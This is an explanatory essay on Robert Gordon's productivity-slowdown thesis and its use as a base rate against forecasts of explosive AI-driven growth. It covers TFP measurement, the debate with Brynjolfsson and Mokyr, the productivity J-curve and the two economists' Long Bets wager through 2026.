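# Robert Gordon's "The Rise and Fall of American Growth" as a base rate against explosive AI growth

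## Gordon's thesis and the numbers behind it, 2000 to 2016

*The Rise and Fall of American Growth* is a 2016 book by Robert J. Gordon, a macroeconomist at Northwestern University, about how American living standards have changed since the Civil War. Gordon argues that inventions from the late nineteenth century, chiefly electricity and the internal combustion engine, transformed life in the United States between 1870 and 1970, and that no later inventions can do the same. He calls this period the "special century". He thinks computers and the internet changed life much less, and he forecast slow growth until 2040.

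Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make the economy grow by 10 or even 30 percent a year. Gordon's book has since also served as a base rate against these forecasts, meaning that its record of what comparable technologies did in the past is the starting estimate for what AI will do. How much weight that record deserves depends on what Gordon measured and how he reasoned from it.

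Gordon was born in 1940, wrote his doctoral thesis under the growth theorist Robert Solow, and has spent much of his career on measurement problems. In the 1990s he sat on the Boskin Commission, which examined errors in the US consumer price index. Wellisz (2017) titled his profile of Gordon *Prophet of Pessimism*, after Gordon's description of himself. Wellisz reported Gordon's message to American millennials that they will not have twice their parents' standard of living, as earlier generations did.

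### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, because they have more schooling, or because somebody has found a better way to do the job. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to isolate the last of these. It is the output growth left over after accounting for growth in labour and capital, and it is Gordon's main measure of innovation. Modica (2017), in *Productivity and progress*, points out that TFP also picks up better organisation as well as better machines.

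The formula appears in Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?*, where TFP goes by the name of multi-factor productivity:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours + capital's share × growth in capital)

Capital's share is typically about one-third and labour's two-thirds. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 percent, hours by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent. The inputs account for ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2 points of the growth, and the remaining point is TFP growth. Labour productivity rises by 2 percent (3 − 1). Half of that rise comes from TFP growth and half from "capital deepening", the effect of giving each hour of work more capital (⅓ × (4 − 1) = 1). In the book, Gordon also subtracts the contribution of rising education.

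Because TFP is a remainder, every mistake in the other terms ends up in it. It may also understate the effect of innovation, because firms buy new capital largely because someone has invented something worth buying. *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon 2014) makes this point with a line from the economist Evsey Domar that without technical change, investment would amount to "piling wooden plows on top of wooden plows".

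### What the great inventions changed, and why only once

Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, sorts the great inventions into five groups: electricity and its spin-offs; the internal combustion engine; running water, indoor plumbing and central heating; chemicals, plastics and drugs; and communication and entertainment devices such as the telephone, phonograph, radio and film. Together they make up what historians call the second industrial revolution. The first was that of steam, cotton and railways, and Gordon counts computers as the third.

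Much of his case rests on what daily life was like beforehand. In 1870 American homes had no electricity and bedrooms had no heating. A survey from the 1880s found that the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. City transport ran on horses, each of which dropped 20 to 50 pounds of manure a day. Gordon classes 87 percent of the jobs of 1870 as unpleasant (farming, manual labour, domestic service), against 22 percent in 2010. Between about 1890 and 1930, urban houses gained electricity, gas, telephone, water and sewer connections. Cars went from almost none in 1900 to 89 for every 100 households in 1929. Infant mortality fell from 22 percent in 1890 to under 1 percent after 1950, and life expectancy at birth rose from 45 years to 72 over the special century.

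These improvements can happen only once, as when a city house is connected to a water main. Gordon makes the general point with arithmetic: a share cannot exceed 100 percent, and an infant death rate or a gap between winter and summer room temperature cannot fall below zero. His favourite example is travel speed, which rose from the pace of a horse to the 550 miles per hour of the Boeing 707 in 1958. Airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. The United States also went from three-quarters rural to four-fifths urban, and that shift is over. Growth theorists call these level effects, meaning that a technology raises output to a higher level and growth is fast only during the rise.

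Gordon's argument establishes that the growth from each great invention eventually runs out, but not that nothing comparable will follow. In 2012 he warned against predicting an end to innovation and listed famous pessimists who had been wrong, including the Western Union managers who dismissed the telephone in 1876. He adds a judgement about the inventions that did follow.

Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, says that progress since 1970 has gone mainly into entertainment, communication and the handling of information, while food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions improved more slowly than before. He thinks the digital revolution finished early even in the areas it changed most. Computers were printing telephone bills in the 1960s, airlines had reservation systems in the 1970s, and bar-code scanners and cash machines were spreading by 1980. The web then replaced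 paper catalogues and filing cabinets. By 2005 offices had flat screens, and their equipment hardly changed over the next decade. He says much the same of shops and banks.

To illustrate the contrast, Gordon used to ask audiences whether they would rather keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or have every gadget invented since then but use an outhouse. People laughed because the answer was obvious. The choice is somewhat loaded, because it compares the entire value of plumbing with one decade's additions to computing. It works better as a comment on the years 2002 to 2012 than on computers as a whole.

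### The growth rates

Gordon's thesis depends on the statistics. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) gives the book's growth rates for output per hour. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016), a magazine article on the book, quotes the book's growth rates for total factor productivity (TFP).

| Period | Output per hour, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
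| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 1.38 (average with 2004–15) | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 2.26 | about 1.0 |
| 2004–2014 | 1.38 (average with 1970–94) | about 0.4 |

Growth was also slow before 1920, with output per hour rising 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920. Education and capital deepening contributed about the same amount to growth in 1890–1920, 1920–70 and 1970–2014, so almost all of the faster growth in 1920–70 came from total factor productivity (TFP). From 1970 to 2014, TFP grew 0.64 percent a year, a third of its 1920–70 rate.

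Gordon also estimates the computer's contribution by comparing actual output per hour with two earlier trends. In 2012 American workers produced $53.90 of output per hour, in 2005 prices. Gordon calculates that they would have produced $49.60 if the slow trend of 1972–96 had continued, and $83.20 if the fast trend of 1948–72 had continued. The internet boom therefore closed about 13 percent of the gap between the two trends.

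Other data show the same alternation of fast and slow periods, but with a relatively stronger computer boom. A Federal Reserve table, built on figures by the economist John Fernald, puts innovation's contribution to labour productivity growth at 2.08 percentage points a year in 1948–73, 0.53 in 1974–95, 1.80 in 1996–2003 and 0.50 in 2004–16. Fernald's series covers the business sector and Gordon's covers the whole economy, so the levels need not match. But the boom came close to the postwar pace in Fernald's series and reached only about half the 1920–70 pace in Gordon's, so the claim that it was short is better supported than the claim that it was weak.

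Gordon also thinks the official figures miss more of the improvement in living standards before 1970 than after. Real GDP leaves out most of the value of clean water and lower child mortality, and the consumer price index did not cover cars until the mid-1930s. If he is right, growth has slowed more than the table suggests.

### Why the peak came so late

Edison's light bulb and Karl Benz's engine both date from 1879, yet the fastest growth came after 1920. Gordon attributes the delay mainly to slow diffusion. Electricity had little effect outside exhibitions and department stores before 1900. It reached nearly all urban homes by 1929, and factories made most of their switch from steam to electric power between 1915 and 1929. Later inventions that depended on these, such as household appliances, air conditioning, television, interstate highways and jet travel, kept productivity rising until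 about 1972, when, in his view, they were exhausted as a source of growth.

Diffusion alone does not fully explain the timing of growth. Gordon calls the slow growth in output per person between 1906 and 1928 "a puzzle", because cities were acquiring cars, power and plumbing in those years. TFP growth peaked in the 1940s, and Gordon brings in other causes to explain the years 1928 to 1950, which Modica notes he calls "the Great Leap Forward". New Deal laws strengthened unions, which raised wages and shortened hours, pushing firms to economise on labour. During the Second World War, factories learned by doing under extreme pressure, and the number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945, with the government paying for much of the new capacity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes this account of the war years. If Gordon is right, part of the peak came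 from policy and war rather than the great inventions, which makes the special century a less pure measure of what a technology can do.

### The headwinds and the forecast to 2040

Besides slower innovation, Gordon expects headwinds, which are other forces that hold back the growth of people's incomes. In 2012 he listed six: an ageing population, stalled education, rising inequality, globalisation, the costs of energy and environmental policy, and household and government debt. He subtracted their effects one by one from a growth rate of 1.8 percent a year and arrived at 0.2 percent for the consumption of the bottom 99 percent of earners. He conceded that he had chosen the final figure for "shock value", since it matched Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700.

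Gordon wrote the 2014 paper partly to correct the many readers who had taken his 2012 paper as a prediction that invention would stop. He now separated the two sources of slowdown. GDP per person had grown 2.0 percent a year from 1891 to 2007. Of the headwinds, he expected inequality to cost 0.5 points a year, demography 0.3, and education 0.2, with higher taxes and benefit cuts costing another 0.2. Subtracting these left 0.8. Subtracting another 0.6 for slower innovation left 0.2 again. He stressed that this last step required no forecast of technological decline, because the decline had already happened around 1972. He assumed that the next forty years would be as inventive as the previous forty.

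The book's forecast uses the same method with different numbers. Gordon sets aside 1994–2004 as a one-off, takes the 1.38 percent average of the years on either side, and subtracts 0.18 points for education, which leaves output per hour growing at 1.20 percent a year. He expects retiring baby boomers to reduce hours worked per person by 0.4 percent a year, inequality to take another 0.4 points off growth in the typical person's income, and taxes and benefit cuts to take off 0.1.

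| % a year | 1920–2014 | Forecast, 2015–2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.26 | 1.20 |
| Output per person | 2.11 | 0.80 |
| Income of the median person | 1.82 | 0.40 |
| The same, after taxes and transfers | 1.69 | 0.30 |

In 2014 Gordon attributed about two-thirds of the slowdown to the headwinds, but in the book's table most of it comes from slower productivity growth. The bottom row falls by 1.39 percentage points, and 0.88 of that is the drop in productivity growth from 2.26 to 1.38, before any headwind is counted. The two accounts differ mostly because in 2014 he counted all of the future drag from inequality as new, whereas in the table median income was already lagging behind the average before 2014. Inequality and taxes affect who receives income, not how much the economy produces, so only the table's first two rows matter for a forecast of total output.

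Dropping 1994–2004 lowers the starting point of Gordon's forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point, more than the whole education headwind. With that decade included, output per hour grew by 1.62 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. In his 2014 paper, Gordon included those years and forecast 1.3 percent. Excluding them amounts to assuming that nothing like the internet's effect on productivity will happen again before 2040.

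Gordon still forecast productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year, which would make an hour of work 35 percent more productive in 2040 than in 2015. He expected this growth to come from robots, AI, 3-D printing and driverless vehicles. At the 1920–2014 rate, the gain over those 25 years would be about 75 percent.

### The doubts of 2000 and what followed

Gordon had tested his scepticism once before, during a boom. By 2000 US productivity had grown faster than in 1913–72 for four years, and many commentators were announcing a new industrial revolution. In a paper that year, Gordon asked which parts of the economy were accelerating. If computers were making their users more innovative, TFP growth should have risen in the industries that bought them; if they were merely more capital, only labour productivity should have risen there. After removing the growth he attributed to the business cycle,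 a little over half a percentage point a year, Gordon found that the TFP acceleration was entirely in durable manufacturing, which includes computer production and made up about 12 percent of the private economy. Trend TFP growth had slowed slightly in the other 88 percent.

Gordon explained this by diminishing returns. Computing power was getting cheaper very quickly while human time stayed fixed, so each addition of computing power went to a less valuable use. The economic historian Paul David had argued in 1990 that computers, like electric motors, would pay off after a long delay. Gordon thought instead that their greatest benefits were probably already a decade or more in the past.

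Over the next four years, Gordon's scepticism looked wrong. Although the stock market crashed and investment in information technology fell, productivity kept growing quickly, by 2.54 percent a year over 1996–2004 on his later figures. Growth then slowed to 1.33 percent a year between 2004 and 2013. In 2012 Gordon concluded that his initial scepticism had been "appropriate". On the main question, whether the boom would last as the effects of electricity had, he was right when many others were not.

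His reasons held up less well. By 2014 he was explaining the strong years after the crash by the time firms need to learn to use new equipment, citing research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Airport check-in kiosks, for example, were built on 1990s technology but installed only in 2001–04. David had described the same kind of delay, though a much longer one. Gordon also reported in 2014 that productivity had stopped moving regularly with the business cycle after the mid-1980s, which makes the cyclical subtraction in the 2000 paper hard to defend.

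Gordon sometimes erred towards optimism too. In his 2010 paper *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, he forecast 1.7 percent annual growth in output per hour for 2007 to 2027. The actual rate between early 2010 and late 2013 was 0.75 percent, and he had cut the forecast twice by the time the book appeared.

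## The dispute with Brynjolfsson, Mokyr and economic historians, 2012 to 2020

Gordon's best-known opponent is Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist of technology then at MIT, who debated him at the TED conference in 2013. Brynjolfsson accepts that productivity growth slowed, but he doesn't think we can infer much about the future from it. He, Rock and Syverson made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), a chapter that first circulated in 2017. By their figures, US labour productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995 to 2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005 to 2016, while investors and engineers were growing more excited about AI. They consider four explanations: the technology is overrated, which is Gordon's view; statisticians are missing its output; firms are wasting the gains in fights over the same profits; or the gains are late, which is their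 own view.

### Delay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used US data since 1948 to regress average productivity growth over ten years on the average for the previous ten. An extra percentage point of labour productivity growth in one decade was associated with less than 0.1 extra points in the next, and the earlier decade explained under 1 percent of the variation. If growth was 1.3 percent in the last decade, their equation predicts about 2.1 percent for the next, well above Gordon's forecast of 1.2 percent. However, the period since 1948 contains only about seven separate decades, so the test could easily miss a real link between one decade's growth and the next. Gordon also averaged over more than thirty years, not ten.

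For historical evidence, they compared computers with "portable power", their name for electricity and the internal combustion engine together. They laid US labour productivity since 1970 over the series for 1890 to 1940, shifted by eighty years, and found the two curves looked much alike.

| | Portable power | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth for about 25 years | to 1915 | to 1995 |
| Acceleration | 1915–24 | 1995–2004 |
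| Slowdown | 1924–32 | from 2004 |
| Second acceleration | 1933–40, at 2.7% a year | not yet by 2016 |

The electrification of factories shows why the first gains took so long. At least half of American manufacturing plants still had no electric power in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began. Early adopters mostly wanted cheaper power and kept the old layout, in which one central source drove every machine. The big gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Firms also had to reorganise to benefit from computers, and their productivity gains from computer investment kept growing for about seven years. Online shopping, which people were already hyping in the late 1990s, made up 0.2 percent of US retail sales in 1999 and took another two decades to approach 10 percent.

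The second acceleration deserves less weight. It began at the bottom of the Great Depression, when idle factories were returning to use and, on Gordon's account, the New Deal was raising productivity. The modern slowdown had lasted twelve years by 2016, compared with eight in the earlier case. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors concede that the parallel does not guarantee another acceleration. They conclude only that the gains from one technology can arrive in several waves.

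Gordon replies that computers have already given their boost to productivity growth, between about 1995 and 2005. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock summarize his position in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2020), describing that growth as a "onetime dividend" from installing computers across the economy. They add that on this view AI is just another layer on top of existing computing, and will prompt fewer further inventions than earlier technologies did. Brynjolfsson thinks AI is a general-purpose technology in its own right, because it can spread across the economy, keeps improving and leads to other inventions.

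Gordon's reply counters the claim that the main benefits of computers still lie ahead, but it doesn't apply to a new technology with its own benefits. His own history makes a second wave look quite possible, because household appliances, air conditioning and interstate highways extended the gains from the great inventions for decades after factories and homes had electricity.

People who accept the delay argument disagree about how long the delay will be. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"*, Henderson (2019) expects AI to spread more slowly than Brynjolfsson expects. She describes an accounting firm that planned to cut its graduate hiring by 75 percent within four to five years, and worries that job losses on that scale could provoke a backlash against the technology.

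### The productivity J-curve

Delay also distorts the statistics. A firm adopting a new technology spends money retraining staff, rewriting procedures and reorganising departments. This creates lasting value that national accountants mostly don't count as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives the example of a firm that builds an online ordering system and teaches its customers to use it.

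Suppose such a firm has 100 workers and normally produces $10 million of goods a year. In year 1, ten of the workers build the system, so the firm produces only $9 million. The system lasts three years and brings in an extra $0.4 million a year, an annual return of just under 10 percent on its $1 million cost. The workforce and the counted capital stay the same.

| Year | Goods, counted ($m) | System built, not counted ($m) | Official TFP | True TFP |
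|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2–4 | 10.4 | 0 | 104 | 100 |

In year 1 the firm appears less productive because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not what they made. In years 2 to 4 it appears unusually productive because statisticians count the extra sales but not the system that produced them. Official TFP dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. True TFP never changes, so the rebound in this example is a return on earlier spending, not a sign of faster innovation.

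For a whole economy, the size of the error depends on how fast the uncounted investment is growing:

understatement of TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here *s* is counted investment in the technology as a share of output, and *m* is the market value associated with each dollar of that investment. If software investment is 2 percent of output, grows 5 percentage points faster than capital and has an *m* of 10, official TFP growth is too low by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no net error from research and development, where uncounted investment is large but steady.

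They infer *m* from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the difference should reflect unrecorded assets. An earlier study found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with roughly $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4, and they used $10 for their main calculations. The method therefore relies on the stock market pricing these firms correctly, which is a big assumption for technology companies around 2000.

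In the final version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting hidden investment in computer hardware and software raises the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure. The gap built up over decades.

The J-curve doesn't necessarily explain the slowdown. In the 2018 draft, which had a larger overall correction, official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–17. Corrected growth fell further, from 2.53 to 0.85 percent. Firms had also made large uncounted investments during the internet boom, so the correction raised growth in both periods. AI was also too small to matter for most of those years. By the draft's rough calculation, uncounted AI investment would have had to be about three or four times the counted amount to explain the shortfall in GDP growth in 2017 alone.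 The authors thought this possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years.

International evidence supports the same conclusion. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed firms in five countries over 2006–2020. They found that official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year in the United States, but by much less in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. Productivity slowed in nearly all rich countries after 2004, including 28 of the 29 countries other than the United States in the OECD data that Brynjolfsson used in 2017. A measurement problem largely confined to the United States can't be the main cause of such a widespread slowdown.

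So the slowdown Gordon describes remains after accounting for the J-curve. The J-curve casts more doubt on his forecast, because one would expect weak official growth early in a large investment boom whether or not the technology eventually pays off.

### Better tools for science

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, made a more basic objection. In essays from about 2014, he argued that past inventions don't limit future ones, because technology gives scientists better tools that speed up discovery. Astronomers could not have found Jupiter's moons without the telescope, and modern biologists depend on computers and gene sequencers. Their discoveries then lead to further technology, including better instruments.

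Mokyr repeated his case in November 2026 on the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't*, a year after winning a Nobel prize in economics. One of the hosts, Luigi Zingales, recalled a debate in New York in about 2013 in which Gordon said that inventors had already picked the low-hanging fruit, and Mokyr answered that science provides ladders to reach the higher fruit, which may be better. On the podcast, Mokyr said that technological progress "doesn't run into diminishing returns" and that history offers no evidence that people will run out of ideas. When the other host asked whether AI might merely rework existing knowledge, he replied that much innovation recombines existing ideas, and that this gets easier as knowledge becomes more accessible. He worries instead about politics and institutions, and he thinks AI investment is "something of a speculative bubble".

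The claim about diminishing returns is too strong. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each researcher now produces less progress than before in computer chips, crop yields and new drugs, a finding Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise in their 2020 paper. Research teams are growing, and inventors are older when they make their first invention, probably because they have more to learn first. Progress has continued partly because more people do research. In 2020, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors hoped that AI would make research easier, but they were not sure that better tools would outweigh these difficulties.

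Gordon predicted that invention would continue at its pace since the 1970s, not that ideas would run out. Scientific instruments and computing improved enormously in that period, but TFP growth stayed slow, so better tools are evidently not enough to bring back the growth of the special century.

Mokyr is right that we can't infer from a list of completed inventions how many remain. But he doesn't give a growth rate or a date, so his argument mostly widens the range of possible futures. It would be stronger if scientific tools could do the research themselves, a possibility that is central to the later forecasts of explosive growth.

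### Free goods and missing output

Some economists, including Mokyr, have also suggested that the slowdown is partly an illusion. People spend hours a day on free search engines, social networks and online videos, and GDP includes little of the value they get from them. GDP can fall when people become better off, for example when a free online map replaces one they used to buy.

Chad Syverson, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, tested in 2017 whether the missing value was large enough to explain the productivity slowdown. He compared actual US output with what it would have been without the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap had reached about $3 trillion by 2015, or more than $9,000 for every American. Studies of how much people would need to be paid to give up free digital services have found large values, but not nearly enough to fill the gap.

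Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the error had grown. If statisticians miss a tenth of output every year, the growth rate they report is still correct. If growth had really stayed at 2.8 percent a year between 2004 and 2015, instead of falling to the official 1.3 percent, they would have had to miss an additional 1.5 percent of output each year, and by 2015 true output would have been about 18 percent higher than the official figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies, using different methods and data, that all conclude that mismeasurement is not the main explanation for the slowdown.

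Gordon replies that the statistics missed even more before 1970, and his opponents largely accept this. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors themselves cite radio, television, antibiotics and vaccines as older inventions whose benefits GDP mostly missed. No one has fully counted the missing benefits in both periods, so it is hard to say how much larger the true slowdown was than the measured one, but free digital goods are not enough to make the optimists' case.

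Gordon's point complicates the use of his book to forecast GDP. If much of what plumbing and medicine did for people never appeared in GDP, the growth rates of the special century are a poor measure of how much those inventions mattered. Another technology could transform daily life without raising measured growth much, or could raise it a lot with less effect on daily life.

### How many industries drove the growth

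Economic historians have questioned the special century itself. Gordon once described American TFP growth from 1891 to 1972 as "one big wave", which he attributed to a few clusters of great inventions. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, checked this for 1899 to 1941 by building new estimates for 38 industries. Their figures cover about 80 percent of the private economy, compared with 50 percent in the data most researchers had used, and take better account of workers' rising education. They multiplied each industry's TFP growth by its share of output to find its contribution to growth.

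TFP grew by 1.3 percent a year over the period, rather than the 1.7 percent in the older data. The industries tied to the great inventions supplied just under 40 percent of that growth. Their contribution rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year in 1899–1909 to just over 0.8 points in 1929–41. The rest came from all over the economy, including construction, farming and food. Bakker and colleagues credit the American economy's ability to adopt new methods and let better firms replace worse ones.

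This way of counting is arguably unfair to the great inventions. When a farmer replaces horses with a tractor, the gain is counted under farming even though it depends on the internal combustion engine. When Bakker and his co-authors tried to allow for such spillovers, they found that the great inventions could account for up to 55 percent of TFP growth in the 1930s. Their data also stop in 1941, before the highways, air conditioning and jet travel that Gordon includes in the same wave. The journal version, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), reaches a milder conclusion, that the great inventions were important but dominated growth less than their predecessors had in the British industrial revolution.

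Their results fit a broad wave of growth better than one driven by a few inventions. They also leave a gap in Gordon's explanation of the slowdown. If the great inventions had accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the 1.89 percent annual TFP growth of 1920–70 and then stopped contributing, TFP would still have grown by about 0.9 to 1.1 percent a year, well above the 0.64 percent Gordon reports. The comparison is rough, because the shares come from an earlier period, but it suggests that progress in the rest of the economy also slowed.

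Growth since the 1970s has had a much narrower base. According to an analysis published by the Cato Institute, industries that produce information technology made up only 2.5 percent of output over the postwar period but accounted for most US TFP growth after the slowdown began. This supports Gordon's view that computers did less for the rest of the economy than electricity and engines had done. But even the great inventions, with spillovers included, added only about one percentage point a year to American TFP growth in the 1930s, which is small compared with the gains in today's boldest AI forecasts.

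## Gordon on AI and the productivity bet, 2018 to 2026

Gordon extended his scepticism about computers to AI. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) compared quarters with the same unemployment rate so that booms and recessions would not distort the trend. US economic growth had fallen from 3.2 percent a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4 percent in 2006–16. Half of the fall came from slower productivity growth and half from slower growth in hours worked. A technology that only made workers more productive would therefore have to add about 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth to offset the productivity slowdown, and 1.8 points to restore the earlier rate of economic growth.

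### How much work AI can affect

In March 2025, Gordon said of AI, "It's not going to be a revolution," in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*. He expected AI to raise productivity, but not in the way electricity or computers had. Growth had been modest over twenty years of smartphones and apps, which he called minor next to having "trucks instead of horses". He also doubted that AI could automate enough tasks to matter much for the whole economy.

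This last argument is fairly strong against a return to the productivity growth of 1920–70, but much weaker against a moderate improvement. Suppose that AI affects the work of only a quarter of all workers, and that they each produce about as much as other workers. Productivity grew by about 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s. To bring the whole economy back to the 1920–70 pace, those workers' productivity would have to grow by an extra 7 percent a year, which would be extraordinary. To raise growth from 1.1 to 1.8 percent, it would have to grow by only about an extra 2.8 percent a year. The calculation leaves out anything AI might do for the other three-quarters, for example through new discoveries.

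Brynjolfsson, by then at Stanford, cited his own research on customer service agents, some of whom became up to 34 percent more productive using a language model. If a quarter of all workers made that gain once, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 8.5 percent, or 0.8 points a year over a decade. This estimate is generous because it applies the top of the range to every job. Goldman Sachs forecast a gain of 15 percent over ten years once firms had widely adopted generative AI, or about 1.4 points a year. Its economist Joseph Briggs told Marketplace that the effects on the whole economy still looked "quite negligible", and the bank estimated that only about 6 percent of US companies were using the technology.

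### The bet

By this time Gordon and Brynjolfsson had money on the question. They had registered a $400 wager on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. McAfee (2026), in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, quotes the wording:

> Private Nonfarm business productivity growth will average over 1.8 percent per year

The period runs from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Brynjolfsson bet on the prediction and Gordon bet against it. "Productivity" here means labour productivity. The sector excludes farms, government, non-profit institutions and households, so it covers about three-quarters of GDP.

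Gordon bet against Brynjolfsson mainly because productivity growth had averaged only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s and would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win. Brynjolfsson argued that AI was a general-purpose technology that affected almost every industry and sped up discovery. He warned that productivity might dip first while firms reorganised, a pattern known as the J-curve.

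The bet's wording doesn't mention AI. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity grows fast enough for any reason, and Gordon could have won even if AI had helped a great deal but something else had held productivity back. The threshold is also modest, since productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, according to official statistics. Gordon was therefore betting that growth in the 2020s would stay well below the postwar average, which is a much stronger claim than saying AI will fall short of electricity.

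In May 2026 Gordon said he was "clearly going to lose" the bet, according to a newsletter from the staffing company Kelly Services that summarised a Bloomberg report. He also estimated that about a third of white-collar jobs in the United States would be transformed or eliminated within five years.

The second statement is harder to reconcile with his earlier ones. At a low estimate, a quarter of American workers have white-collar jobs, so a third of those jobs would account for about 8 percent of the workforce. If employers eliminated that third and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about 9 percent, or 1.8 percent a year for five years, in addition to growth from any other source. The true effect would be smaller, because many of the jobs would change without disappearing and some displaced workers would move to less productive work. Still, Gordon's estimate allows for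 a larger effect than "not going to be a revolution" suggests.

### What it would take for Gordon to win

The growth rate below which Gordon wins is easy to work out, ignoring small compounding effects:

break-even growth = (10 × 1.8 − years elapsed × average growth so far) ÷ years left

When Gordon conceded, the latest figures ran to the first quarter of 2026. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives average productivity growth of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. With 6.25 years of the bet gone, he could win only if growth over the remaining 3.75 years averaged less than (18 − 13.1) ÷ 3.75, or about 1.3 percent a year.

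His position has since worsened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in November, puts average growth at 2.2 percent a year through the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour is now about 16 percent higher than at the end of 2019, and Brynjolfsson needs it to be 19.5 percent higher by the end of 2029. Gordon wins only if growth averages less than about 1.0 percent a year over the remaining three and a quarter years. Growth of 1.2 percent, his book's forecast for the whole economy, would leave the ten-year average at about 1.9 percent, and he would lose the bet.

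Revisions could still move the result a little. In September 2026 government statisticians updated the national accounts, raising productivity growth by 0.2 points in both years, to 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Both changes went against Gordon. A recession would not necessarily help him either. In a 2022 paper on the pandemic, Gordon and Hassan Sayed explained that firms had at first cut hours more than output, which raised output per hour, and that the gain reversed as they rehired.

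These pandemic swings don't explain why Gordon is losing the bet. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, regards the jump and fall as mostly a statistical illusion, caused by changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their equipment. After the swings ended in mid-2022, growth ran at about 2.2 percent a year, the same as the average since 2019.

Gordon's income forecasts have not necessarily failed, even though his bet did. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose only 1.0 percent after inflation, while productivity rose 2.1 percent. Workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Gordon's inequality headwind mostly concerned differences among earners rather than workers' share of output, but in both cases typical incomes grow more slowly than the economy.

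### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the 2025 data showed the United States moving from the investment phase of AI into a "harvest phase", in which earlier spending on reorganisation and training starts to produce measurable output. Fortune (2026) reported this alongside the doubts of Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who said that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

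Timing is a problem for Brynjolfsson's case. Growth picked up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and while AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. Syverson, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson, concludes that AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause. He suggests that another may have been the unusually high rates at which Americans changed jobs and started businesses during the pandemic, since these changes began at about the right time to explain the pickup. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflected causes older than the spread of generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

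One version of the AI explanation survives this objection. Daniel Rock, who co-wrote the J-curve papers, told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear there. This fits the dates better, but it is hard to test because firms adopted machine learning gradually, with no clear starting year. If it is right, the growth since 2022 is weak evidence of what newer models will do.

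A more direct test is whether productivity growth has picked up more in the industries that use AI most. Syverson calculated how much each sector contributed to national productivity growth in 2007–19 and in 2019–25, and compared the change with the share of the sector's firms that had adopted AI by 2025, giving more weight to larger employers. Information, finance and professional services use AI most, while mining, construction, hotels and restaurants use it least. The contributions of sectors with more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance.

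Retail weakens the correlation considerably, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector is poor statistics. Even then, the correlation would not show that AI caused the faster growth. The industries that adopt AI first are mostly those that can move work online, which the pandemic pushed them to do, and Gordon himself expected this faster digitisation to raise productivity slightly.

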